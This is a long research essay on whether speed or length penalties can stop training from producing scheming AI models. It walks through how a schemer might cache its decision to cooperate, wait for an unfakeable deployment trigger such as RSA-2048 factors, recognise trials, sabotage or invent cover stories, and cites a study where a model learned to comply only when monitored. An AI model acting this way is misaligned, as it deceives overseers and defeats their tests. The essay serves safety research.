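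This works only if the schemer's extra time is larger than each increase in the budget. Suppose the honest model needs 200 steps and the schemer 210. If developers raise the budget five steps at a time, they reach 200, the honest model succeeds and they stop. If they raise it from 190 to 210, both models fit within it, and the schemer wins because it is 1,000 bits shorter.

The post measures the budget in whole runs of the network, which is far too coarse for a schemer like Carlsmith's. In his example, scheming takes ten steps, or one layer of a thousand-layer network, so a single extra run provides more than enough computation for it. Even adding one layer at a time would add the ten steps that scheming needs. The procedure is more promising if scheming requires a long stretch of written reasoning and the model has no memory that lets it reuse its conclusions in later episodes.

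Testing on unseen inputs would expose a lookup table that fits a small budget, but a schemer would pass those tests on purpose. So developers can experiment to look for the point where the penalty starts to hurt generalization, at least for the kinds of unfamiliar input they think to try, but they have no comparable test for whether the penalty is strong enough to prevent scheming.

In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger argues that knowing some speed prior would favour honest models is little help if nobody knows how to find it. A developer who sets the penalty too low gets a scheming model that behaves perfectly in training, so its behaviour there doesn't distinguish it from an honest one.

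### Penalizing circuit size

A penalty on circuit size has no w to tune, because counting gates already fixes how storage trades off against computation. In the parity example each gate took about 20 bits to describe, so storing a 1,000-bit goal would take at least 50 gates, or 1,000 gates at a less efficient one gate per bit. Ten steps of scheming take more gates than the stored goal if each step uses over five gates in the first case or over 100 in the second. A step of real reasoning could plausibly use that many. Circuit size also favours the general multiplication circuit over the table by a wide margin. By these rough numbers, the penalty meets both conditions, except that it still favours the narrow rule for spheres.

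Hubinger has since given up on circuit priors. In the 2024 debate under Belrose and Pope's essay, he wrote that he seemed unable to find any prior that reasonably rules out deceptive alignment. He was more optimistic about experiments than theory.

Setting the penalty this way may not work, because a model given varied tasks may run an internal search that can have its own balance between simplicity and speed. Developers could set w well above the floor and still get a model whose internal search effectively uses a w below it. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* calls this the biggest obstacle to an effective speed prior. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior*, whose author is anonymous, doesn't fully accept Hubinger's proof that minimal circuits can be deceptive.

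Training would also have to get very close to the smallest circuit. *getting up to speed* points out that, if a conjecture in complexity theory holds, an efficient method for finding smallest circuits would break private-key encryption. Gradient descent therefore probably gets near the minimum without reaching it. If the smallest scheming circuit is only 0.1% larger than the smallest honest one, getting within 1% of the minimum isn't enough to rule out scheming.

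*Training Trace Priors and Speed Priors* proposes instead to target calculations whose results never change during training. Its prior replaces each of these with a constant and does not penalize deep circuits, so it does not favor lookup tables. This might work against a schemer that keeps checking whether to stop pretending, because that check always gives the same result in training. But a program that checks distant spheres for collisions also gets the same result every time if the spheres never mix in training, and the prior would remove that check too. A speed penalty has the same problem, because it rewards removing a schemer's unused check in the same way as removing a safeguard that the training data never needed.

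### Penalizing only mastered problems

Penalizing length only on problems a model already solves seems a good way to protect general methods. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), the accuracy of three Qwen3 models depended on reasoning length mainly for maths questions they got right between a quarter and three quarters of the time. Length made little difference on easier and harder questions. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model whose developers penalized length only on questions with a high success rate. The model's reasoning became much shorter, and its training reward stayed about the same.

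These methods put little pressure on a schemer. Li and colleagues compare each response with the median and longest of the model's own correct responses. If all the correct responses open with the same 200 tokens about whether to cooperate, both reference lengths grow by 200 and the penalty doesn't change. If only some do, those tokens don't lower the reward of a response that stays below the median. They lower the reward of a response above the median by about 0.03 in the earlier example, where the median is 4,000 tokens and the longest response is 10,000.

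*Intern-S2-Preview* uses an even gentler method. It gives longer correct solutions less weight, but the weight is always positive, so training still makes a correct response with a scheming passage more likely, though by less than a shorter correct response.

Mastery can also come from memory, and the penalty then favours the memorized answer over a longer calculation.

A penalty could in principle be stronger for useless reasoning than for useful reasoning. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives a larger penalty to steps that contribute less to the answer. This method had the same average accuracy as a penalty spread evenly over the steps (53.4%), but used 3,486 tokens instead of 4,676. A fixed penalty on every step severely hurt performance on AIME, the hardest type of problem.

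If a scheming passage contributes nothing to the answer, this method would penalize it heavily but only lightly penalize the reasoning that solves the problem. Scheming would then have a high w and the algorithm a low one, as the workable range requires. But the study did not test the method on schemers. The method might treat a scheming passage as useful if it ends with a decision to solve the problem carefully. It might also treat a check as useless because it rarely changes the answer in training, even if the check matters on unfamiliar problems.

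### When training overlooks small differences

The workable range depends on training always picking the lower-cost solution, however small the difference. Real training has slack, so it may not do this. In *On "slack" in training*, Carlsmith compares a low-slack process to a financial firm that fires anyone who falls behind, and a high-slack one to a firm where people drink martinis at lunch and only need to make some profit sometimes.

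If training ignores any cost difference smaller than d bits, the range of workable penalties narrows from both ends. The honest model must beat the scheming one by at least d bits, which raises the minimum penalty to (s + d) / r, and the algorithm must beat the table by at least d bits, which lowers the maximum. With r = 10, s = 1,000 and a table of 1,000 products, the two limits meet at about 168 bits per step when d is 684 bits, only 2% of the algorithm's total cost at that penalty. With 10,000 products, the range stays open until d reaches about 15,800 bits.

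Carlsmith suspects that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, has less slack than the reinforcement learning that follows, where length penalties usually act. He thinks developers may be able to reduce slack by training longer and on more data, and he leans towards doing so because it would make the model more predictable. But less slack doesn't help training distinguish between solutions that score the same. In his example, if the only gold things a model sees are coins, no amount of pressure will reveal whether it wants coins or anything gold.

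Experiments give mixed evidence on how sensitive training is to small penalties. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026), models chose between a shorter and a longer wording. Without a length penalty, their preference for the shorter wording ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the random starting point. Any penalty above zero pushed every run to the shorter wording, though the shift was more gradual when training also held the model close to its original behaviour. So a small penalty can decide the outcome if nothing else distinguishes the options and the model tries both.

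In *The Halt Vector* (2026), however, a plain length penalty on competition maths shortened responses by only 5.9%, from 6,280 tokens to 5,911. This is weak evidence that training would remove a passage making up 0.1% of a response, because there was plenty of other text to cut first.

Developers could increase the penalty until it overcomes the slack, but this would bring them back towards the ceiling. *Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment* summarizes Hubinger's 2022 view that biasing models towards less computation is unlikely to be viable because the models wouldn't perform competitively. In *Musings* he took a milder view, that a move towards speed would probably increase safety but might reduce performance too much. Carlsmith grants that using less capable models would at least help with scheming.

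### Would training remove a short scheming passage?

*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, a 2025 post, predicts the result of an experiment that would test much of this. Developers would take a reasoning model that starts its chain of thought with a short scheming passage and give it about as much reinforcement learning as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, with a mild length penalty. The post gives a 75% chance that training would not remove the passage. That figure allows for the experiment failing for incidental reasons, and the post's author is often more confident in the claims behind such predictions.

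The post gives two reasons, slack and poor exploration. Exploration matters because GRPO, the training algorithm, compares a model's responses to the same problem with one another. If 99% of responses open with the passage, all eight attempts at a problem contain it about 92% of the time. In those cases, there is no shorter attempt without the passage for the penalty to reward.

Even when a response leaves out the scheming passage, its reward rises only a little. *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a 2026 write-up of experiments on small models, uses a penalty that multiplies the reward for a correct answer by 1 − α × σ(z). Here α is the strength of the penalty, z is how many standard deviations longer the response is than the average correct one, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. At α = 0.4, a correct response of average length gets a reward of 0.8. If lengths have a standard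 deviation of 1,000 tokens, adding a 100-token scheming passage lowers that reward by about 0.01. The model would lose the same amount on average if its chance of a right answer fell by just over one percentage point.

The experiments in that write-up were not about scheming, but they show that a penalty of this strength can already change how a model approaches unfamiliar tasks. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on maths and then asked it to count the spelling mistakes in a 2,500-token text that contained one. The original model usually checked word by word and was right 94% of the time. After training with the penalty, it was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had skimmed paragraph by paragraph. Accuracy on AIME held up, so maths scores alone would not have revealed the change. The drop is only moderately strong evidence, at about 2.3 standard deviations. Asking the model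 to work step by step restored the careful method.

The model chose between skimming and checking at the start of its reasoning, which is also where the predicted scheming passage would be. This is some evidence against the prediction, because it shows that a length penalty can change a model's opening plan, not just its wording. But skimming saves far more tokens than dropping a short passage would.

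No published experiment seems to have tested this prediction. The closest is *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026), which gave the open model Kimi K2.6 the goal of helping as many people as possible over time and taught it how oversight works, without showing it how to scheme. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for following business rules that conflicted with that goal, such as selling customers a more expensive plan than they needed. In every training episode, the model could find out that someone was monitoring it.

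Before this training, the model followed the rules 1 to 18 percentage points more often when monitored, depending on the task. After 20 training steps, the gap was 43 to 95 points. A control model without the implanted traits showed no such gap in two of the three tasks, and its gap in the third came mostly from plain rule-following. So reinforcement learning strengthened a disposition the model already had.

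The reward had no length penalty, so the study doesn't show whether one would have helped. It does show that r extra steps of scheming led to a higher score than this model's usual behaviour. Responses that followed the rule earned the reward, and most of them contained reasoning about the monitor. A length penalty would have to favour responses that followed the rule without that reasoning, and the model produced few of them. In the sales task, it followed the rule in about 10% of monitored episodes before reinforcement learning, and a judge model attributed 71% of those cases to scheming.

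The 2025 post suggests another way short reasoning could help, even if a length penalty can't remove a scheming passage directly. The same weights produce a model's quick answers and its long reasoning, so good character in one should carry over to the other. The post predicts, with 80% confidence, that a model trained to behave well without reasoning would need at least 1.5 times as many examples to learn to scheme when it reasons. Developers could then require quick answers on some tasks and allow long reasoning on the rest, so the model could still learn general methods for hard problems. But a factor of 1.5 is a modest obstacle. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues' model learned to behave very differently with and without a monitor in only 20 steps, although its implanted traits gave it a head start.

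## Could a model built from stored rules still scheme?

The objection to speed penalties assumes that a penalty is either too weak to rule out a schemer or strong enough to produce a model that relies on stored answers and narrow rules. But some of a schemer's reasoning reaches the same conclusion every time, and a model can store that conclusion just as it can store the product of 47 and 86.

### Three programs

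*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* compares three simple programs. Suppose developers are training a chatbot to serve customers well:

- The honest program stores a description of what the developers want and searches for the reply that best achieves it.
- The slow schemer has a simple goal of its own, such as making paperclips. On every run it notices that it can't make many paperclips now but might later, concludes that it has to get through training first, works out that its overseers want polite service, and provides it.
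- The fast schemer stores both its own goal and the developers' objective. It tests whether it is still in training. If it is, it pursues the developers' objective, and otherwise it pursues its own goal.

All three need the same search routine and general knowledge, and all three spend the same time on the task itself. The post's formulas for the remaining costs have one term for each row below. The numbers are invented, but they match the earlier example in which a schemer saves 1,000 bits and takes ten extra steps:

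| Part of the program | Honest | Slow schemer | Fast schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored version of the developers' objective | 1,200 bits, 1 step | none | 1,200 bits, 1 step |
| Simple goal of its own | none | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Code that links the task to the outside world | none | 100 bits, 1 step | none |
| Planning for the outside world | none | 5 steps | none |
| Working out the developers' objective | none | 5 steps | none |
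| Test for deployment | none | none | 200 bits, 1 step |
| Total | 1,200 bits, 1 step | 200 bits, 11 steps | 1,500 bits, 2 steps |

The slow schemer beats the honest program when the penalty is below 100 bits per step and loses above that. The fast schemer is 300 bits longer than the honest program and one step slower, so it loses at any penalty, but it beats the slow schemer above about 144 bits per step. A strong penalty therefore makes the schemer that stores more the one that comes closest to winning.

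The post's example of a deployment test is checking whether anyone has factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Finding those primes is far beyond today's computers, but checking a proposed answer takes a single multiplication, so the test takes little computation. Developers can't make the test pass in training because they can't produce the factors. A schemer that used it would ignore every fake escape opportunity they staged.

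Carlsmith argues that a model waiting for such an obvious signal may never get one, or may get one only after it has done a lot of useful work for its developers, including work that closes off ways to escape.

The post's author concludes that the fast schemer narrowly loses to the honest program, so training would not produce it on its own. At 200 bits per step, it trails by 500 bits, or about 30 parameters at 16 bits each. A gap that small might not matter if training has any slack.

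The comparison also covers only one route to scheming, in which training prefers a schemer among programs that perform equally well. A model could instead pick up a bad goal early in training, before it understands its situation, and protect that goal later, once it does understand. The post's author expects such a model to know that the penalty works against its goal. It might leave information outside its weights for later versions of itself, or try to influence how training changes it (gradient hacking). A schemer that got its goal this way could end up with a stored test that training would never have favoured.

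### Storing the decision to cooperate

The slow schemer repeats its whole argument on every run, although the conclusion never changes. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger points out that a model with memory can store what it has worked out. If it stores its idea of what the developers want, the speed penalty applies only to looking it up.

Suppose the slow schemer replaces the 100 bits of code that linked the task to the outside world with a 200-bit stored conclusion, "do well in training". It reads the conclusion in one step and still takes five steps to work out the developers' objective. It now uses 300 bits and six steps, which is 100 more bits and five fewer steps than before, so storing the conclusion is an advantage at any penalty above 20 bits per step. A penalty strong enough to handicap the slow schemer is therefore more than strong enough to favour caching.

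Caching also raises the lowest penalty that works against scheming. The honest program is now 900 bits longer than the schemer and five steps faster, so it is favored only above 180 bits per step, up from 100. In the multiplication example, the table of 1,000 products is favored over the algorithm above 172 bits per step. Penalties between 100 and 172 would have ruled out both the schemer and the table, but with caching no penalty does.

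If the model can also keep the developers' objective in a memory that doesn't count towards its length, it needs only two steps, and the threshold rises to 900 bits per step. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior* gives the same warning about memory that lasts from one training episode to the next. The time a thought takes is then spread over all the later episodes, which may leave no effective speed penalty. A commenter suggests penalizing thinking time per chess move or per predicted word, which would work even in one long episode. But ten steps of planning spread over 1,000 moves would add only a hundredth of a step to each move.

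Carlsmith answers that a conclusion cached in the weights takes up parameters, just as a goal does. He thinks a conclusion stored in external memory starts to look similar, though he allows that there may be important differences. If external memory does count towards length, a schemer that stores everything is longer and slower than the honest program, as the fast schemer was.

In the comments on the 2022 post, its author argued that an honest program could also save space by storing only the aim of finding out what people want and doing it, then working out the details each time. If that aim took 250 bits, the program would use 250 bits and five steps. It would beat the original slow schemer at any penalty above about eight bits per step, and the caching schemer at every penalty. If the aim took 400 bits, the honest program would again need a penalty above 100 bits per step to win. The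 commenter replied that "I want X" is shorter than "I want to figure out what the environment wants", but eventually agreed that a schemer that works out the developers' objective is either slower or more complex than an honest program that does the same.

So the threshold depends on how many bits it takes to make a model aim at what its developers want. Carlsmith thinks it takes few, since a capable model already represents such concepts, but nobody has measured the number.

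His other reply is that training might keep the stored habit and drop the goal behind it. Once "do well in training" is a habit, a model without the schemer's own goal would behave identically in training and be 100 bits shorter. That model would no longer be a schemer, but it wouldn't be honest in the earlier sense either, because its only aim would be to do well in training.

A speed penalty wouldn't help remove the goal, because an idle goal takes no computation. A preference for short programs would help, and so might weight decay, which cleared out memorized answers in the modular addition networks. But in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argues that once a model is scheming, its score no longer depends on its goal, so gradient descent stops changing the goal except through pressures such as weight decay. If those pressures are weak, the goal could last a long time. The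 deployment test could also keep the goal connected to the rest of the program.

Carlsmith also expects some of a schemer's decisions to be harder to store than others. The decision to do well in training is the same on every run, but whether a particular moment is a good time to escape depends on the circumstances. The model has to keep checking, especially if developers keep changing their traps. A model that uses the RSA-2048 test avoids this work by ignoring every opportunity except one. A stored test for something more common, such as a particular date, would be met sooner, but developers could fake the date.

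### When the model does its own searching

Some models may find new methods as they run instead of using methods they learned in training. Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that a speed penalty may not protect against scheming in such models. He used the smallest circuit that solves a task to represent the fastest program.

Suppose the training task consists of small problems that each supply some labelled pictures and ask for labels on new ones. With only a few problems, Hubinger expects the smallest circuit to be a lookup table. Each new problem adds to the table, until it is larger than a circuit that learns from the supplied examples, as developers' own training procedures do. The learning circuit searches for a method of classifying the pictures and then runs it.

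A limit on total computation favours an adequate method that is quick to find, which may not be the fastest to run. Levin's search, for example, takes about twice as long to reach a program that is one bit longer. Suppose it finds a scheming method after 1,000 steps that takes 210 steps to run, and an honest method after 2,000 steps that takes 200. Finding and using the scheming method once takes 1,210 steps, against 2,200 for the honest one. The honest method takes fewer steps in total only if the model uses it more than 100 times.

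Hubinger's proof assumes that the smallest circuit for some family of tasks works by searching, and that the search finds a deceptive method on at least one of those tasks. He then combines the tasks into one large task. The same circuit is the smallest for the combined task, so there is at least one task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

A commenter noted that the proof doesn't rely on any property of deception, or even on the circuit doing a search, so it would work just as well for any other kind of behaviour. The proof therefore doesn't support the claim that search would find a deceptive method in the first place. Hubinger agreed that the result was more general, and said he had included his account of search to make the assumptions plausible.

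Another commenter questioned whether the fastest program would search at all. The commenter argued that people use machine learning to recognise images because they can't write the program directly, but a direct program would be faster. Similarly, a strict enough speed penalty should replace the search with its result. The commenter imagined a program that identifies its task and runs the best stored method for it, much like a bundle of heuristics. Hubinger replied that a giant lookup table would need a very large circuit, and that some families of tasks are too big for a table. He gave the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped curve, where he doubted that anything could do much better than moving downhill step by step. The commenter accepted that a table would lose but still expected good heuristics to beat a general search.

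*Should we rely on the speed prior for safety?* (Carauleanu, 2021) addresses the same question by comparing how a plain lookup table and a learner grow with the number of tasks. The table's length grows linearly and its lookup time logarithmically. Carauleanu suggests that the learner's length grows only logarithmically, and that its running time is constant at first and eventually grows about as slowly as the table's. If so, a prior that penalizes both length and time should favour the learner once there are enough tasks.

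A wider variety of tasks favours the learner, even if it is much slower. Suppose the table needs 1,000 bits per task, while the learner needs 20,000 bits in total and takes 10,000 more steps per run. With 1,000 tasks, the table scores better if the speed penalty is above 98 bits per step. With 10,000 tasks, the penalty must be above 998. Developers who add tasks to prevent memorization may therefore end up with a model that searches.

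Carauleanu acknowledged that a compressed table might also grow only logarithmically, which would remove the learner's advantage. A commenter, Gwern, replied that a good compressor would itself be a learned algorithm. Complete tables of chess endgames take up petabytes, while a program that can compute them takes kilobytes. Gwern expected a penalty on both space and time to produce a mixture, with a few megabytes of tables for the most common endgames and calculation for the rest.

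The answer also depends on what developers penalize. Another commenter pointed out that a hash table, which calculates where each entry is stored, takes about the same time to find an answer however large it grows. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano basically agreed that a table is always faster than learning if the program can read only the part it needs. A circuit can't do that, because all its gates count towards its size. So Hubinger's worry is most serious for penalties on circuit size, which seemed best at ruling out big tables.

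Carauleanu also suggested that a penalty built into training might constrain the inner method after all, since gradient descent can change every part of the model. In the example above, the schemer's ten extra steps count towards the total, but they add less to it than finding the honest method does. Hubinger called it an open problem to find a penalty that makes a model apply the same penalty in its own search.

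Neither Hubinger nor Carauleanu tested these theoretical arguments on a trained model. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* cites work by Ortega and colleagues as a sign that networks can pick up learning algorithms without developers intending it, but Hubinger accepted in the comments that their proof shows something narrower.

### Triggers and plans

A lookup table can contain a harmful answer without scheming. Similarly, a language model trained on many examples of the same programming mistake may reproduce it, even if in some sense it knows the correct code. In his talk, Hubinger counts this as dishonesty but not as scheming, because the model has no further aim.

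A commenter on the 2022 post gave a less obvious example, in which developers train an agent to keep diamonds safe and judge its work through cameras. The agent may learn to fool the cameras, and the post's author accepted that a speed penalty wouldn't prevent this. But he didn't count it as the kind of deception he was analysing, because the agent has no secret objective and has only learned to do what looks good on camera.

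A stored trigger is closer to scheming. A model could contain the rule "if the factors of RSA-2048 appear, delete the files", and it would pass every test that left out those factors. Security researchers call such a rule a backdoor. It could do real damage, but it can't adapt. If someone moves the files, the rule fails, and if developers find the trigger, they can train the model to respond to it differently. Hubinger expects that a schemer trained after falling for a fake escape opportunity may instead learn to be more careful about which opportunities it treats as real, and so hide better.

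It is also unclear why training would put such a rule in a table. A speed penalty favours storing answers that earn reward, and this answer earns none because the trigger never appears during training. The rule would have to come from somewhere else, such as an attacker who tampers with the training data.

The fast schemer has a stored trigger too, but it responds by searching for ways to achieve its own goal. This requires a general planner that can work towards either objective. The commenter who gave the diamond example doubted that gradient descent would produce a planner so separate from its goals. The post's author replied that the argument gets stronger if a goal is a large collection of heuristics, because a second goal then takes up much more space. He also thought that a model without a separable planner was very unlikely to switch goals smoothly, since it would lack heuristics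 for the new one. For example, a chatbot trained on customer service would not learn rules for making paperclips.

Carlsmith makes a related point by imagining two people who stack bricks in a desert for a million years. One loves stacking bricks, and the other does it for money to spend on paperclips. He expects the first to be better at it, because a person who cares about bricks develops tastes and habits that suit the work. If a model's goals are similarly tied to its heuristics, a schemer might do worse at its training task than a model that cares about the task. He considers this speculative and gives it little weight.

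Real models may fall somewhere between a table and a planner. Hubinger expects a penalty on average running time to make scheming depend on the input. On an easy question, answering directly is fastest, so the model has no use for deception. On a question that needs long reasoning, deception may still be the easiest way to reach a good answer. Such a model would resemble the multiplication program that looks up common products and calculates the others, except that the part that calculates could also scheme.

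The parts of scheming differ in how well a model can store them:

| Part of scheming | Can a model store it? |
|---|---|
| The conclusion that it should do well in training | Yes, because it is the same every time |
| What the developers want | Yes, but a full description takes away the schemer's advantage in length |
| A test for one fixed signal | Yes, though the signal may never come |
| A goal of its own | Yes, but the goal has no effect without a planner |
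| Judging whether a new opportunity is real | Only if it resembles one the model has rules for |
| Cover stories | Only for questions it has prepared for |
| A plan for what to do after it stops cooperating | Only a fixed one, which fails if circumstances change |

Cover stories are hard to store because the questions vary. Carlsmith compares an innocent person and a murderer who are both asked about the night of the murder. The innocent person only has to remember it, while the murderer has to invent details and keep them consistent. The murderer can memorize an alibi, but a detective can ask about something it doesn't cover.

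A schemer that sabotages its developers' work during training constantly needs fresh reasoning of this kind. Carlsmith considers this the scariest type of scheming and the type training is most likely to penalize, because sabotage takes extra thought and lowers the model's score. A schemer that only waits needs much less reasoning, because it can store its decision to cooperate and a crude test for when to stop cooperating, and a speed penalty would barely affect either.

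## Is a brittle model safer than a schemer?

Suppose a speed penalty stops training from producing schemers, but the resulting model relies on stored answers and narrow rules. Schemers and brittle models both do well in training and can fail badly afterwards, so whether developers are better off depends on how the failures differ.

### How the failures differ

A brittle model's errors serve no goal, and many do little harm, as when Hubinger's sphere program lets two spheres pass through each other. A schemer fails on purpose and can wait until failing would help its goal the most, which is probably when its developers are least able to stop it. One such failure could do more damage than thousands of ordinary mistakes.

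Companies run many copies of a model with the same weights, so if a brittle model has no rule for some kind of input, every copy lacks it. An event that puts this input in front of many copies at once, such as a new tax law or a market crash, makes them all fail together. A backup model from another company may help less than expected. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) cites research suggesting that the errors of different models become more alike as the models grow. Copies of a schemer can fail together without any shared event, because they have the same goal and can reach the same conclusion about when to act. Carlsmith notes, though, that a takeover needing several AIs would also require them to coordinate, which makes it harder for each one to judge whether the time is right.

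An outsider can trigger a brittle model's failures by searching for inputs its rules don't cover, as in the cyclic attack on KataGo. A schemer is harder to trigger because it would be as suspicious of a fake opportunity staged by an outsider as of one staged by its developers. But if a schemer is waiting for a stored signal, anyone who learns the signal and can produce it could trigger the schemer.

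Brittle models and schemers also differ in how they can be repaired. When developers find a gap in a brittle model, they can add examples that cover it, and Zhao and colleagues' models needed only a tiny share of the missing data. With the Go programs, though, each defence left room for new attacks. Retraining a schemer after it falls for a trap may only make it more careful. Still, Carlsmith expects that catching a real schemer trying to escape would greatly help research on scheming and efforts to persuade others of the danger.

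### What 3,000 clean trials show

The remaining difference is whether the model hides the failure during tests. Suppose a model passes 3,000 independent trials on randomly chosen inputs. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, its chance of passing them all would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%, and a higher failure rate would make that less likely. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model fails on less than about 0.1% of inputs like these.

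For a brittle model, this limit stops holding when new kinds of input appear. Suppose that a year later, 2% of inputs are of a kind that never came up in the trials, and the model fails on half of them. Its failure rate is then at least 1%, ten times the limit. The testers can recover from this because a brittle model fails on a given kind of input as often in a trial as in real use. They can list the kinds of input they expect and run 3,000 trials on each, or 60,000 trials for 20 kinds. They can also keep sampling real inputs after release and send any that fit none of the listed kinds to a person. If someone is attacking the model, random sampling isn't enough, and the testers have to search for failures as an attacker would.

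For a schemer, the limit doesn't hold even if the inputs stay the same, because the model chooses when to fail. Suppose it would sabotage one in every 100 tasks that it believes are real, and it recognises 99% of trials as trials. Only about 30 of the 3,000 trials look real to it, so it has about a 74% chance of passing them all. A brittle model that failed on 1% of the same inputs would have less than one chance in a trillion. To get the original limit on how often the schemer sabotages tasks it believes are real, the testers would need about 300,000 trials, and no number would be enough if it recognised every trial.

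So testing for brittleness requires varied trials, but catching a schemer requires trials that the model can't tell from real use, or evidence other than behaviour, such as the model's written reasoning.

A speed penalty could help with this even if it doesn't remove schemers. Recognising a trial takes thought that a schemer also needs for its task. If time pressure lowered the share of trials the schemer recognises from 99% to 90%, about 300 of the 3,000 would look real to it, and its chance of passing them all would drop to about 5%. The penalty wouldn't help against a schemer that waits for a fixed signal its developers can't fake, because that schemer would treat every trial as a trial.

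### The case for expecting a mess

Some researchers think the schemer is the less likely of the two dangers. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that fears of a superintelligent AI with the wrong goal usually assume it will be "supercoherent", meaning that everything it does serves that goal. He argued that an AI could instead be a "hot mess" that behaves in inconsistent and self-defeating ways, as people often do.

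He and Hägele's group later tried to measure this. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, such as always choosing the same wrong answer. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The paper's main score, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It runs from 0, when all the error is bias, to 1, when all of it is variance.

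They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, 500 programming tasks, and questions about safety topics such as self-preservation. On every task and model, errors were less consistent on questions where the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need longer reasoning, so they also split the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. Errors were much less consistent in the longer half, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

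As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the researchers call the second trend noisy. They also trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped curve. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

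Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry about goals that developers train into a model by mistake, and think their results make research on that problem relatively more important.

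Inconsistent errors are also easier to reduce. The researchers asked o4-mini each science question 320 times and averaged its answers in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, so averaging ten answers left about a tenth of the variance of a single answer, but bias didn't change.

That last result matters for speed penalties because a model that relies on stored rules can fail consistently. If one of Zhao and colleagues' models answers CCYRN every time it should answer APPLE, its error-incoherence on that question is 0, and averaging 32 attempts gives CCYRN again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar failure in an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and consistently went to the old location, because it had learned a shortcut. So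 even if Hägele and colleagues are right that future failures will be mostly inconsistent, their evidence is about a different weakness from the one a strong speed penalty is supposed to cause.

### Does the score measure incoherence?

The definition has drawn criticism from several directions. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, scored some invented sets of nine answers with the original study's code:

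| Nine attempts at a question with three options | Score |
|---|---|
| Right eight times, wrong once | 1.000 |
| Right once, the same wrong answer eight times | 0.125 |
| Right four times, the two wrong answers three times and twice | 0.997 |
| Each option three times | 0.940 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the worst possible score, slightly worse than a model that guesses at random. The score compares each attempt with the model's most common answer. If that answer is correct, bias is zero and the code counts every error as variance, even if errors are rare.

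Measuring incoherence as a share of total error can make better models look less coherent. Suppose a small model answers 100 questions ten times each. It gives the same wrong answer every time on 50 questions and makes a mistake one time in ten on the rest, for 500 consistent errors and 50 scattered ones. Its incoherence score is about 50/550, or 9%. A larger model is always wrong on only ten questions and makes a mistake one time in 20 on the rest, for 100 consistent errors and 45 scattered ones. It makes fewer errors of both kinds, but its score is about 45/145, or 31%.

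Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data, including how often two attempts at the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general knowledge questions, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in each of three open model families. This is strong evidence against the claim that larger models become less coherent on hard questions. It is weaker evidence about reasoning length, because models are less accurate on questions that need long reasoning, and in the example above, lower accuracy pushes the score down.

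*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* raises a separate problem with the finding about reasoning length. It suggests that on many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long argument can support more. Any model's longer attempts would then spread over more answers because of the questions themselves. The critique does not dispute the correlation between length and spread, but argues that it may reveal little about the models.

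*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, by a writer who posts as RobertM, makes the most important criticism for the comparison with schemers, which is that the study more or less assumes them away. One of the study's researchers replied that a schemer is a clear case of bias, since it consistently causes an outcome its developers don't want. But that is true only once the schemer acts. RobertM wrote in the same discussion that a schemer could look incoherent but friendly while researchers are measuring it. In the testing example, the schemer would make only honest mistakes during trials it recognises, and these could be as scattered as a non-schemer's. Another commenter pointed out that random play is often the best strategy in a game. A schemer that chose at random when to sabotage its work would also add to the variance.

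RobertM also imagines a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. It would score as almost completely incoherent, and he asks why that should reassure anyone. The researcher replies that this is somewhat reassuring, because any wrong goal the model pursued would vary between copies and from one moment to the next.

The team accepted part of the criticism and revised the accompanying blog post. They agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name for how consistent errors are between attempts, and that some of their writing overstated what the results mean for superintelligent AI. David Johnston, a commenter who defended the study, still said it provides only extremely weak evidence that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming. He thinks a capable planner with a wrong goal would normally fail consistently, so inconsistent failures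 are slight evidence against such a planner existing.

Newer models look fairly consistent when the questions are clear. Graham and colleagues wrote 175 questions with either high stakes or an obvious good answer, and asked each model every question 20 times. On average, 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5, took about 1.06 positions per question, where 1 means all the answers were compatible. The researchers designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions, so they don't claim it proves the models are coherent. They also note that some apparent attempts to evade oversight largely went away when the instructions were clearer.

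### Why a brittle model is no comfort

A model doesn't need a goal to cause a disaster. Hägele and colleagues note that people already use AI to write critical software and help set bail. If a bail system has a narrow rule that is wrong for some group of defendants, it repeats the same error for every member of the group until somebody notices. Averaging reduces scattered errors, but not repeated ones like this. It also often isn't possible when a system acts in the world, because some results, such as a reactor meltdown, can't be undone.

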